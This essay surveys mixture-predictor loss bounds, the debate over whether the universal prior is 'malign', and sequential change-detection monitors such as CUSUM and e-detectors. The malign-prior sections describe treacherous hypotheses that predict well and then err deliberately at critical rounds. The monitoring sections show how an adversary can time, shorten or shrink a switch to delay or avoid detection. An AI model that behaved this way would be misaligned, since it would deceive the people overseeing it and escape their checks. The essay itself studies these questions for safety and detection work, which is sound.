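A predictor can avoid choosing between hypotheses by averaging over them. Suppose it gives each hypothesis μᵢ a starting weight wᵢ, with a total of at most 1, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its probability for a whole sequence of outcomes x is then

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so if the true hypothesis μ has weight w, ξ(x) is at least wμ(x). Now measure the error on each round by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Over the whole sequence, these losses add up to −ln ξ(x). It follows that

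−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w).

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w) for a sequence of any length, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. If w is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total excess is at most 69.3 nats.

The result is easier to see when every hypothesis makes definite yes-or-no predictions and the predictor gives the answer with more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half the surviving weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because the true hypothesis always survives. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 mistakes.

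Over a million rounds, that is an error rate of at most one in 10,000. But the bound holds wherever the mistakes fall, so if there are 100 or fewer critical rounds, the predictor could get every one of them wrong. A clean record doesn't necessarily reduce the number of mistakes still possible. If W is the total weight of the hypotheses that have survived so far, the predictor can still make up to log₂(W/w) mistakes. Successful rounds reduce W only by eliminating hypotheses that got one of those rounds wrong, so a hypothesis that is right until it switches later still counts toward W.

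The predictor can make a mistake on the critical round only if the hypotheses that were right until then but are now wrong have at least as much total prior weight as those that are still right. It therefore predicts correctly if the true hypothesis has more prior weight than all the hypotheses that first go wrong on that round combined.

The bound of 100 also depends on averaging. A predictor that follows only the heaviest surviving hypothesis may eliminate just one hypothesis per mistake, so it could make nearly 2¹⁰⁰ mistakes if that many hypotheses are heavier than the truth. Michael Cohen, who works on the theory of safe learning algorithms, made this comparison in the discussion of Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Cohen thought the worst case "preposterous" in practice, since about half of those heavier hypotheses would probably fail on the first observation.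 That is a good reason to expect rapid early progress, but it doesn't apply to hypotheses that err only at a chosen time.

Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if its probabilities converge with probability one to the true ones whenever some computable process generates the outcomes. A mixture over all computable processes meets this standard. But the standard doesn't limit how long convergence can take, so a universally reliable predictor can still fail on any given critical round. The mixture is reliable because it gives every computable process some weight. It doesn't need to favor simple processes, and Sterkenburg doubts that the theory adds any support for Occam's razor. A mixture that started with most of its weight on grue-like hypotheses would be just as reliable in this sense.

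No predictor that a computer could run can meet the standard either. For any such predictor, someone can compute a sequence in which every outcome is one that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns the pattern, although the pattern is computable. Sterkenburg traces this argument to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

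In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that switching hypotheses might have more weight than the true hypothesis under the universal prior. Xu (2020) sets out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some programs in the prior simulate whole worlds that contain agents with goals. These agents might predict someone else's data accurately so that their program gains weight, and then err on purpose when an important decision depends on the prediction. We call such a program a treacherous hypothesis.

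The argument first requires that worlds with agents have short descriptions. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules, takes only a few bytes to write in the most compact programming languages. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life and an instruction for reading output from the grid might together take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so any program that fitted them would have plenty of room for such a world. Nobody has produced such a starting pattern, and the figures are rough guesses.

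The argument also requires that the switch add little to the program's length. A program with the date of the switch written into it is longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program does not have to state the switch explicitly. It can specify the laws and starting state of a world whose agents work out for themselves that they should predict well and when they should stop. Their strategy follows from what the program already specifies, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

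*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) gives other reasons for doubting that simplicity rules out a switch. If the data come from a world containing goal-driven agents, even an honest hypothesis has to describe goals and planning, so a treacherous one can reuse that description. Inserting a short piece of code may also be enough to make any hypothesis treacherous. And Occam's razor at its best only suggests that the truth is among the shortest hypotheses that fit the data, not that it is the shortest. Demski adds that a prior can be close to optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for decisions, if something other than chance determines when its rare errors occur.

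Importance weighting is the step meant to give treacherous hypotheses an advantage. An honest program that simulates physics also has to pick out the data that the predictor sees, such as the readings of one camera on one planet. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, calls these instructions bridge rules, and they can be long. Agents who want influence can avoid some of that length by ignoring data that nobody uses for important decisions. If one decision in 1,000 is important, as Xu supposes, they can give each important one 1,000 times as much weight. They can also concentrate on predictors whose programming language happens to make the agents' own world short to describe, which Xu guesses adds a further factor of between a million and a billion. Together, these factors amount to about 30 to 40 bits.

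### The ratio of treacherous to true hypotheses

Whether the argument succeeds depends on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' total prior weight to that of the true hypothesis. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At 2¹⁰⁰, the treacherous hypotheses could cause a majority-weight predictor to make up to 100 mistakes at times their agents choose.

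Cohen's best guess was that the true hypothesis is simpler than a treacherous one. To predict well, a treacherous hypothesis has to compute the truth, and it also has to compute when and how to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be a shorter program by itself. Christiano answered that part of a program can take longer to write out than the whole. For example, a short program may generate and run a much longer one, and the longer program may be the true hypothesis. Christiano also pointed out that if the competing programs were a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits, or one part in ten billion, would be unsurprising, yet it would change the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

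Christiano's example refutes the general claim that a part is always simpler than the whole, but it does not show that treacherous programs are shorter. Nobody has calculated the ratio for any realistic prediction problem. Both sides argue about which program is shorter, and very small errors in estimating the lengths would reverse the answer.

Kosoy first suggested that a very high ratio would be less alarming than it looked, because it would mean that the observer was probably in a simulation run by such agents. Kosoy later withdrew this and proposed a prior that would allow every hypothesis long bridge rules without penalty, so that the agents would gain nothing from shorter ones. Christiano worried that a hypothesis could use this allowance to select a particular computation from a giant universe that runs every program. Kosoy replied that selecting a program this way would take a far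 longer description than writing it out. Christiano remained uneasy, because a prior can be wrong in many ways and an attacker needs only one of them. Kosoy expected most such flaws to affect the true and treacherous hypotheses about equally, leaving the ratio roughly unchanged.

Another possible change is to penalise slow programs, since simulating a civilisation takes a lot of computation. Demski doubts that this is enough. A treacherous program that needs a long calculation before it can switch could spread the work over many rounds without being slow in any of them. Also, a human brain does roughly the same amount of processing for each output, so a limit strict enough to exclude human-like planning might also exclude most useful predictors.

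### Whether the agents could carry out the plan

Several objections accept that worlds with agents have short descriptions but deny that the agents could use this. Cohen argued in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) that the agents could not know which features of their world the program reads out as its predictions. In one illustration, there are 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, which makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities. The output has no effect on the agents' world, so they have no evidence about which possibility is correct and can only guess, however intelligent they are.

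Christiano accepted the uncertainty but thought Cohen was making the wrong comparison. Only a tiny fraction of output rules would read something the agents control, but the same is true of the data from one particular camera on Earth. The agents could also write the same message in many places, choosing those that simple output rules were most likely to read. They would only need to make their message easier to read than the camera data, which requires much less than knowing the correct rule. This reply answers the objection as Cohen stated it, but it assumes that some agents would put great effort into a project whose results they could never observe.

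Another obstacle is that nobody can compute the universal prior. Nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, infers that agents in a computable world could at most simulate people who used a practical approximation of it. Such people would probably favour fast programs, and a program that must first simulate the agents' whole universe is slow. One commenter replied that an adviser can guess how a government chooses between ten experts without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist answered that small approximation errors can have large effects when a system contains a model of itself, as this one does. Nostalgebraist's objection seems stronger against influence on the exact universal prior than against the wider worry that a learned predictor might contain a switch.

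The loss bound offers some protection, because agents who err on purpose lose weight. One reviewer of Xu's essay argued that with enough data, no computable hypothesis can predict better than the universal prior, so treacherous agents cannot keep their influence for long. But the reviewer acknowledged that nobody can compute how much data is enough, and that the guarantee fails if the data depend on the predictor's own output. The guarantee also concerns only lasting influence, and the agents may want just one well-timed error.

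Wyeth once rejected Christiano's malign prior argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff's method does not assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. It would therefore treat it as a coincidence in need of explanation that its data come from an instrument built by intelligent beings. A simulation run by agents who care about decision-makers would partly explain this. But Wyeth lists many conditions that the agents' world would have to meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who want different things. Wyeth guesses that the Solomonoff prior is probably not malign in practice.

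Wyeth also expects a predictor to learn, though slowly, from important moments that pass without interference. Wei Dai, whose reply to an earlier post Wyeth quotes, thought the agents could prevent this learning. After interfering in one simulation, they could start another from the real world's history up to the present, which contains no interference. This is grue with a t that keeps moving into the future, because however long the record without interference becomes, there is always a hypothesis that fits it and diverges next.

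Some participants think the universal prior is not the source of the problem. In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the danger affects any sufficiently powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, does not use Solomonoff's framework. Matolcsi argues that an honest predictor might conclude that simulations of important decisions outnumber the real ones, and shift its forecasts towards what the likely simulators would reward.

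Matolcsi's remedy is to weight each possibility by how much the decision would matter if it were true. Suppose a predictor is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times as much if it is not. After weighting, the real world counts about 1,000 times as much as the simulation, so the decision-maker should give priority to the real world. The weighting reduces the simulators' influence because their simulations take few resources to run and have little at stake. But it helps only a decision-maker who asks for importance-weighted values, since a bare probability would still include the simulators' influence. Matolcsi adds that none of this is likely to matter in practice for some time.

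### What could favour the non-switching hypothesis

The malign prior argument is speculative, but a predictor could switch from reliable to unreliable without containing a simulated civilisation. We need some reason other than fit with past outcomes to prefer the hypothesis that the predictor will stay reliable, because the hypothesis that it will switch fits those outcomes equally well.

Prior odds can come from other predictors that have already faced critical rounds. If two out of 200 comparable predictors failed on their first such round, that is a reason to start with odds of about 99 to one against a switch. This evidence is relevant because we already know which of the two hypotheses was right for each of the 200. But a predictor that someone designed to deceive may not be comparable to 200 that were not designed that way.

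Knowing how the predictor works can change those odds by showing whether it could respond to the importance of a round. A river gauge can't respond to what people will do with its reading, but an adviser who knows the client's plans has enough information to give bad advice only in the important rounds.

Evidence from inside the predictor can distinguish between hypotheses that agree on every past output, because different internal processes can produce the same outputs. Suppose an inspection finds a component that tracks stakes in 80 per cent of predictors that will switch and in 20 per cent of those that will not. If the inspection finds no such component, the odds against a switch quadruple, and an observer who started with a 10 per cent probability of a switch would lower it to 2.7 per cent. Further ordinary successes could not justify this reduction, because both hypotheses predict them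 equally well.

Those percentages have to come from predictors whose later behaviour is known, and an inspection can miss a switch that isn't a separate component. In Xu's version of the malign prior argument, for example, the program contains only the laws and starting state of a world. Someone who read every line would find no mention of a critical round. To find the switch, they would have to examine the reasoning of the agents in that world while the program was running.

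## How quickly a change can be detected

The hypothesis that a predictor will stay reliable and the hypothesis that it will fail at a critical moment can fit its past record equally well. They imply different accuracy after that moment, so each later outcome is evidence for one or the other. The number of outcomes needed to detect the change depends on how far accuracy has fallen and how many false alarms users will accept. For example, a predictor might be right 99 per cent of the time while it is reliable, and then only 90 per cent of the time.

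### Why a long record slows a one-off test

To detect a fall in accuracy from 99% to 90%, the sceptic can keep a running bet against the predictor, starting with £1. Each failure multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 10 (0.10/0.01), and each success multiplies it by 0.909 (0.90/0.99).

While the predictor is sound, the natural logarithm of that wealth falls by 0.071 per round on average. After the switch it rises by an average of 0.144 per round, which is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. After 1,000 sound rounds the logarithm is about −71, and raising it to 4.6, which corresponds to £100, takes about 525 degraded rounds. After 10,000 sound rounds it takes nearly 5,000. Every two sound rounds add about one round to the time the sceptic needs to reach £100.

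The arithmetic is correct, but the sceptic is betting on the wrong hypothesis, that the predictor has been degraded since the first round. A long good record is overwhelming evidence against that, but a user wants to know whether the predictor degraded at some later, unknown date.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed the standard repair in 1954. Whenever the sceptic's wealth falls below £1, the sceptic abandons it and starts again with £1. If Lₙ is the likelihood ratio in round n, the wealth is

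Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1), starting from M₀ = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when Mₙ reaches a threshold b. In logarithms this is a running sum that restarts from zero whenever it goes negative, hence the name CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

After a long run of successes, M is 0.909, whether the run lasted 50 rounds or 50,000. A failure then raises it to 10. Ten successes bring it down to 3.9, and another failure raises it to 39. If 25 successes follow a single failure, M drops below 1 and the failure no longer affects later values. With b = 10,000, four failures in a row trigger the alarm, and so do five failures with up to 24 successes among them.

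Ville's inequality limits what a sceptic can win from a single £1, but under CUSUM the sceptic starts again with a new £1 each time the old one is lost. Over a long enough period, even a sound predictor will produce an unlucky cluster of failures that causes a false alarm. A user of CUSUM can therefore limit how often false alarms happen, but cannot avoid them for ever.

### Shiryaev's rule and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

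In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev gave the problem a Bayesian form. Suppose that in each round a switch occurs with probability ρ, if it has not occurred already. Let Rₙ be the odds, given the first n outcomes, that it has occurred by round n. Then

Rₙ = Lₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

The fraction allows for a switch in this round, and Lₙ then updates the odds of a switch to reflect the outcome. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability of a switch passes a chosen level. If the level is 95 per cent and the assumptions are right, at most 5 per cent of alarms are false.

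With ρ at one in 10,000, the probability of a switch is about 0.1 per cent after a long run without failures. Successive failures raise it to 1.1, 10, 53, 92 and 99 per cent, so a monitor with a threshold of 95 per cent would need five failures in a row.

Often nobody can defend a value for ρ. Dividing the odds by ρ and letting ρ shrink towards zero removes it and gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

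Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

In betting terms, the sceptic adds a new £1 at the start of each round and leaves all the earlier bets running. Each pound is a bet that the switch happened in the round the sceptic added it. If the predictor is sound, every bet is fair, so the expected total after n rounds is £n, the amount paid in. After a long clean run the total settles just below £10, and three failures in a row then raise it to about £110, £1,110 and £11,110 in turn.

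### Average run length and worst-case delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, written γ, which is the expected number of rounds before a false alarm if nothing ever changes. The strictest common measure of speed, introduced by Gary Lorden in 1971, is the largest expected number of rounds from the switch to the alarm, across every possible switch date and every possible history before that date. It therefore covers an adversary who watches the monitor and switches when detection will take longest. With CUSUM, that is when the statistic has just been at its restart level.

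As Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, recount, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure. No rule with the same average run length has a smaller worst-case delay, provided that the rounds are independent and the monitor knows both distributions. For large γ the best possible delay is approximately

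log γ / KL(new, old).

| Accuracy after the switch (99% before) | KL divergence per round | Delay if γ = 10,000 | Delay if γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0039 | 2,353 | 3,530 |
| 95% | 0.041 | 223 | 335 |
| 90% | 0.144 | 64 | 96 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 6 | 9 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the detection delay by only half. The size of the drop in reliability matters far more, since a drop from 99 to 98 per cent doubles the failure rate but takes over 2,000 rounds to detect.

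Ram and Ramdas prove the lower bound by dividing time into blocks slightly shorter than the formula's delay. If false alarms are rare on average, there must be at least one block where a sound predictor that reaches the start without an alarm has at most a (block length)/γ chance of triggering one inside the block. If the switch comes at the start of that block, it can raise the probability of an alarm only in proportion to the likelihood ratio of the outcomes, which almost always stays well below γ in so short a block. An alarm within the block therefore remains improbable, whatever rule the monitor uses.

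The formula is a limit for large γ, so it is only approximate at γ = 10,000, but a cruder argument gives a guaranteed upper bound. The logarithm of the CUSUM statistic must rise by 9.2 to reach a threshold of 10,000, and the last failure can take it at most 2.3 past that. After the change it rises by an average of 0.144 per round, so the worst-case average delay is at most 80 rounds.

### E-detectors

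Both statistics so far require the full probability distribution of the outcomes before and after the switch. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) keeps the bets but drops that requirement. An e-detector is a nonnegative running statistic M such that, if nothing has changed, the expected value of M at any stopping time is at most the expected number of rounds elapsed. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is an example, because without a change the sceptic cannot expect to hold more money than they have paid in.

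This definition is enough to control false alarms. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when M first reaches b. At that moment M is at least b, and its expected value is at most the expected time of the alarm, so the average run length is at least b.

To build an e-detector, Shin and colleagues start a new e-process in every round and take either the sum of the e-processes or the largest one. The e-processes need not come from likelihood ratios. Suppose errors are scored from 0 to 1, and we assume only that a sound predictor's expected error in each round, given everything observed so far, is at most 0.01. Multiplying the wealth by 1 + λ(error − 0.01) is then a fair or losing bet for any λ from 0 to 100. With λ = 9.09, the multiplier is 10 for an error of 1 and 0.909 for an error of 0, as before, and 3.64 for an error of 0.3. The errors may follow any distribution that meets this assumption,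 may depend on one another, and may change distribution from round to round.

Shin and colleagues tested their e-detector on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had a poor season in 2010–11. They assumed only that a margin could not exceed 80 points, and defined the old regime as an expected margin of −1 or worse. They set the detector to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

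For the sum, b is a sensible threshold. For CUSUM, b can be needlessly high, but finding the right lower threshold requires a good model of the old regime or plenty of data from it. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the old regime is poorly understood, because at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM.

Some users cannot tolerate a false alarm every 10,000 rounds and want to limit the chance of ever having one. Shin and colleagues show that this is possible if the sceptic's stakes over all rounds total no more than £1, which means later bets must start very small. The delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the round in which it happens. If the stake in round n is 1/(n(n+1)) pounds and the alarm comes at £20, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. By the same first-order arithmetic as in the table, a fall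 to 90 per cent then takes about 148 rounds to detect if it happens at round 10,000, and about 212 if it happens at round 1,000,000. A long record slows this monitor far less than it slows the one-off test.

### False alarms before a critical round

A rule with an average run length of 10,000 can still have a high chance of raising a false alarm in the few hundred rounds before someone needs to rely on the predictor. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm in round 1 with probability one half, and otherwise in round 19,999, has an average run length of exactly 10,000.

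E-detectors exclude such rules. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an alarm time T comes from an e-detector with threshold b exactly when, for a sound predictor,

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ] / b for every stopping time σ.

One direction follows from stopping at T or σ, whichever comes first. The expected value of the statistic at that time is at most E[σ], and the statistic is at least b whenever the alarm came first. The converse uses the statistic that is 0 before the alarm and b from then on. The inequality is the condition for this statistic to be an e-detector.

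The critical round can be σ. If it comes after 500 rounds on average and b = 10,000, the chance of a false alarm by then is at most 500/10,000, or 5 per cent. The critical round need not be fixed in advance. A client might place a large order only after a run of good forecasts, or bring it forward after a bad run, and the 5 per cent limit would still hold as long as the average stayed at 500.

A limit on the chance of a false alarm by each fixed date would not be enough for this client. Ramdas describes a rule with b = 10 that gives a false alarm in one of the first five rounds with probability one half, and otherwise in round 20. The chance of a false alarm by any fixed round t is at most t/10, but an observer can see in round 1 which case applies. An observer who stays for five rounds in the first case and one round in the second will stay for three rounds on average and meet a false alarm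 half the time, above the inequality's limit of 30 per cent.

The guarantee covers only decisions based on the information that the e-detector allows for. A client who knows in advance which rounds will be hard has more information than that, and could choose a critical round that is unusually likely to come after a false alarm.

### Which changes are detectable at all

Some changes leave too little evidence for any monitor to detect. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) establishes exactly which changes are detectable when outcomes are independent and identically distributed on each side of the change. The monitor must have an average run length of at least γ, and its chance of a false alarm by any fixed round n must be at most n/γ. A change is detectable if the worst-case delay becomes negligible compared with γ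 as γ grows.

A monitor can detect every change it is meant to catch only if there is a list of tests, each using a fixed number of rounds, that together cover all the new distributions in question. A test covers a new distribution if a positive result is more probable under that distribution than under any distribution that counts as sound. The list may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If such a list exists, a monitor can achieve a delay that grows only with log γ.

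For right-or-wrong outcomes, the condition requires that the new failure rate be neither a sound rate nor a limit of sound rates. If any rate below 1 per cent counts as sound, a switch to exactly 1 per cent is undetectable, and the worst-case average delay is at least γ/2. A switch to 1.1 per cent is detectable in theory, but for γ = 10,000 the formula gives a delay of about 190,000 rounds, so the monitor would almost certainly have given a false alarm first.

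One of the paper's examples shows that even a large change can be undetectable. It amounts to a panel of infinitely many advisers who answer a yes-or-no question each round. One adviser is always right, the rest guess by coin toss, and nobody knows which one is good. After the switch, the good adviser guesses by coin toss too. With 1,000 advisers, this would be easy to notice. After 20 rounds, there is only about a one in 1,000 chance that any of the guessers still has a perfect record, so the good adviser's first mistake would reveal the switch. With infinitely many advisers, some have always been right every time by luck, so the panel's answers over any number of rounds look the same with or without a good adviser.

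If the average run length is the only constraint, however, a monitor can appear to detect this change within two rounds on average. The monitor picks one adviser at random, with more obscure advisers less likely to be picked, and raises the alarm at that adviser's first mistake. It also sets a deadline, which is later for advisers it was less likely to pick. It rarely picks the good adviser, but when it does, it waits so long that the average run length reaches γ. Otherwise it picks a coin-tosser and gives a false alarm almost immediately. Anyone comparing monitors by average run length and delay alone would rank this one above CUSUM.

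Ramdas also proves a lower bound on delay that applies at any γ, not only very large ones. For a fall from 99 to 90 per cent with γ = 10,000, the bound implies that no monitor meeting both false-alarm limits can have a worst-case average delay below about 33 rounds. CUSUM guarantees a delay of at most 80 rounds, so the best achievable figure is between about 33 and 80.

### A poorly known baseline

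These calculations assume that the failure rate of a sound predictor is known. If the true rate is 2 per cent but the bets are based on a rate of 1 per cent, each £1 bet against a sound predictor returns £1.09 on average, so the guaranteed run length no longer holds.

A monitor can treat a range of failure rates as sound. Ram and Ramdas show that the detection delay then depends on the KL divergence of the post-change distribution from the closest distribution in that range. If any failure rate up to 2 per cent counts as sound, a fall to 90 per cent accuracy takes about 109 rounds to detect instead of 64. If the limit is 5 per cent, it takes about 446 rounds.

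The alternative is to learn the baseline from the record. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, run a Shiryaev–Roberts sum against every candidate baseline at once and raise an alarm only when all of the sums are large, meaning no constant distribution fits the whole sequence. A long record before the switch helps, because a predictor that switched at the start looks exactly like one that was always that bad. Their delay guarantees require the number of rounds before the switch to be large compared with log b.

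A wrong guess about the new accuracy doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, but it can make detection much slower. Suppose a monitor is tuned to a fall to 90 per cent, but accuracy falls only to 97 per cent. Failures have tripled, yet the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth still falls by an average of 0.023 per round, so an alarm would require a rare cluster of failures. A monitor tuned to 97 per cent would need about 700 rounds. Shin and colleagues address this by averaging several e-detectors, each tuned to a different change, which works because the average is also an e-detector. With three of them, the one tuned to the actual change has to reach three times the threshold, which adds about eight rounds to the 64 needed to detect a fall to 90 per cent.

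### Failures that come in clusters

Suppose a sound predictor fails in 1 per cent of rounds, but always in bursts of four in a row, which occur every 400 rounds on average. Four failures in a row bring CUSUM to 10,000, so the monitor raises a false alarm at the first burst, after about 400 rounds. The overall failure rate matches the assumed rate, but the first failure in a burst is always followed by another.

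E-detectors can handle dependence only if the description of the old regime allows for it. A limit on the expected error given everything observed so far permits many kinds of dependence, but not clustering. Modeling the clustering can help. Saha and Ramdas build a detector for a sequence that moves between two states, in which each outcome may depend on the previous one. For the delay, *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* replaces the KL divergence with the long-run rate at which the log-likelihood ratio grows after the switch, provided this rate converges.

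Users who distrust such models may prefer to measure false alarms on real data, but the usual estimate is biased. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026) point out in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* that it leaves out every test sequence that ended before an alarm. Suppose a monitor with a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per round is tested on sequences of 1,000 rounds. The alarms that occur come after about 490 rounds on average, a twentieth of the true mean of 10,000. Miyagawa and Ebihara use a method from medical statistics that treats the unfinished sequences like patients who were still alive when a study ended. In this example, it would give an average of about 950 rounds. The method removes much of the bias within the range of the data, but any estimate of what happens after round 1,000 requires extrapolation.

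### Late outcomes and short-lived changes

The delays above are measured in outcomes, not rounds. If every outcome arrives 200 rounds late, a fall to 90 per cent takes about 264 rounds to detect. If someone checks one round in ten at random, it takes about 640. The false-alarm guarantee is easier to adapt. Ramdas shows that an e-detector can count only checked rounds, even if earlier results influence which rounds are checked, so unchecked rounds do not use up the allowance for false alarms.

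The theory also assumes that the change lasts. If accuracy falls to 90 per cent for 30 rounds and then recovers, the evidence grows by about 4.3 on average on the log scale, less than half of the 9.2 needed to reach a threshold of 10,000. An alarm during those 30 rounds requires five failures, or four in a row, which has about an 18 per cent chance of happening if CUSUM starts at its restart level. Lowering the threshold to match the average evidence from 30 rounds would reduce the guaranteed run length to about 76 rounds.

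A recent switch, like a brief one, has affected only a few rounds, so the absence of an alarm is evidence only about switches that happened long enough ago. The predictor in the running example has had no failures in 10,000 rounds. If its accuracy had fallen to 90 per cent 29 or more rounds ago, the chance of seeing no failures since then would be under 5 per cent. If it had fallen five rounds ago, the chance would be 59 per cent.

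## Changes that must be caught on the first round

An average detection delay of 64 rounds may be tolerable if all 64 are ordinary rounds, but not if the first is the critical round.

### Loss before the alarm

Suppose a predictor's accuracy drops from 99 to 90 per cent, and people keep relying on it until a CUSUM monitor with an average run length of 10,000 raises an alarm. The monitor needs at most 80 outcomes on average after the drop to do so. If every round has stakes of 1, the expected loss before the alarm is at most 80 × 0.1 = 8. If the first round after the drop has stakes of 1,000 instead, that round adds an expected loss of 100, and the later rounds add at most 7.9. Even a monitor that detected the drop from the first outcome could prevent only the losses from the later rounds.

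Past outcomes help only if the predictor becomes unreliable some time before the critical round. If this happens 30 rounds earlier, CUSUM has about an 18 per cent chance of raising the alarm in time, which lowers the expected loss on the critical round from 100 to 82. To do better, a monitor needs a signal that arrives before anyone acts on the prediction, such as a disagreement between two river gauges.

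### The Shewhart rule

Suppose such a signal arrives every round. While the predictor is reliable, the signal is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of other rounds. After the switch, its mean is μ. Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm whenever a single observation crosses a fixed threshold, regardless of earlier observations.

*Shewhart Revisited* (Pollak and Krieger, 2013) proves that no rule with the same average run length as the Shewhart test has a better chance of detecting a change on the first observation after it occurs. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) proves that this holds even for the worst possible history before the change.

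The signals before the change all come from the sound regime, so they give no information about whether the next one will be different. For a given false-alarm probability in a single round, the best test raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Allowing more false alarms in some rounds and fewer in others would make a change harder to catch in the stricter rounds. Worst-case detection is therefore best when every round has the same false-alarm probability, which is 1/γ for an average run length of γ.

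An alarm threshold of 3.09 standard deviations gives one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, because a standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 with probability 0.001. The chance of catching a shift of μ standard deviations on its first round is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 − μ.

| Average rounds between false alarms | Line | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
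| 100 | 2.33 | 9% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.8% | 46% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.3% | 24% | 90% |

The line does not depend on μ, so it can be set without knowing the size of an upward shift. But reducing false alarms from one per 100 rounds to one per 10,000 makes a shift of 1 about 28 times less likely to be caught on the first round, even though it only doubles the delay in Lorden's formula.

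CUSUM is better than the Shewhart rule if later rounds matter too. With a shift of 1 and γ = 1,000, CUSUM takes about 10 rounds on average to raise the alarm, and the Shewhart rule takes about 55. But if CUSUM is at its restart level when the change comes, its chance of catching the first changed signal is below one in 100,000. The two rules are the same for very large changes. Moustakides calculates that with a shift of 6.18, CUSUM reduces to the Shewhart rule for any average run length up to 1,000, and the worst-case average delay is at most 1.001 rounds.

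Some changes cannot produce a striking reading. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) gives the example of a signal whose mean stays at 0 while its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.2, as might happen if a sensor began to stick. No reading is more than five times as likely after this change as before it, so the chance of catching the change on the first round is at most five times the false-alarm probability, or 0.5 per cent when γ = 1,000.

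Combining several signals can help a great deal, and Pollak and Krieger show that applying a separate Shewhart rule to each signal is not optimal. Suppose a switch raises two independent signals by 2 standard deviations each, and the alarm thresholds are set to give one false alarm per 1,000 rounds overall. Separate thresholds for the two signals catch the switch on its first round 19 per cent of the time, while a single threshold for their sum catches it 40 per cent of the time.

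These figures also determine how reassuring it is when no alarm sounds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the critical round triggers a switch, and the monitor uses the line at 3.09. If a switch would shift the signal by 5, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to 0.3 per cent. The chance falls only to 5.6 per cent for a shift of 3, and to 9.8 per cent for a shift of 1.

### Where to spend the false alarms

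A monitor is more likely to catch a change in a given round if it is set to allow more false alarms in that round and fewer in others. Ramdas gives an example with a shift of 1 and an average run length of 100. The ordinary Shewhart rule has a 9.2 per cent chance of catching a change in round 1, which is the most that any e-detector with a threshold of 100 can achieve. A fast-start rule with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in round 1 raises this to 38.9 per cent, but it improves detection only for changes that happen in that round. To keep the same average run length, it must be slightly stricter from round 2 onwards, and its worst-case average delay is 11.5 rounds instead of 10.8.

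The critical round is rarely round 1, so another result in the same paper may be more useful. Ramdas proves that the allowance for false alarms can grow with any weight known before each round, instead of with time. We can use the stakes as that weight. Suppose ordinary rounds have stakes of 1, one round in 1,000 has stakes of 1,000, and the allowance is one false alarm per 10,000 units of stakes. The monitor can then have a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 in ordinary rounds and one in 10 in critical rounds.

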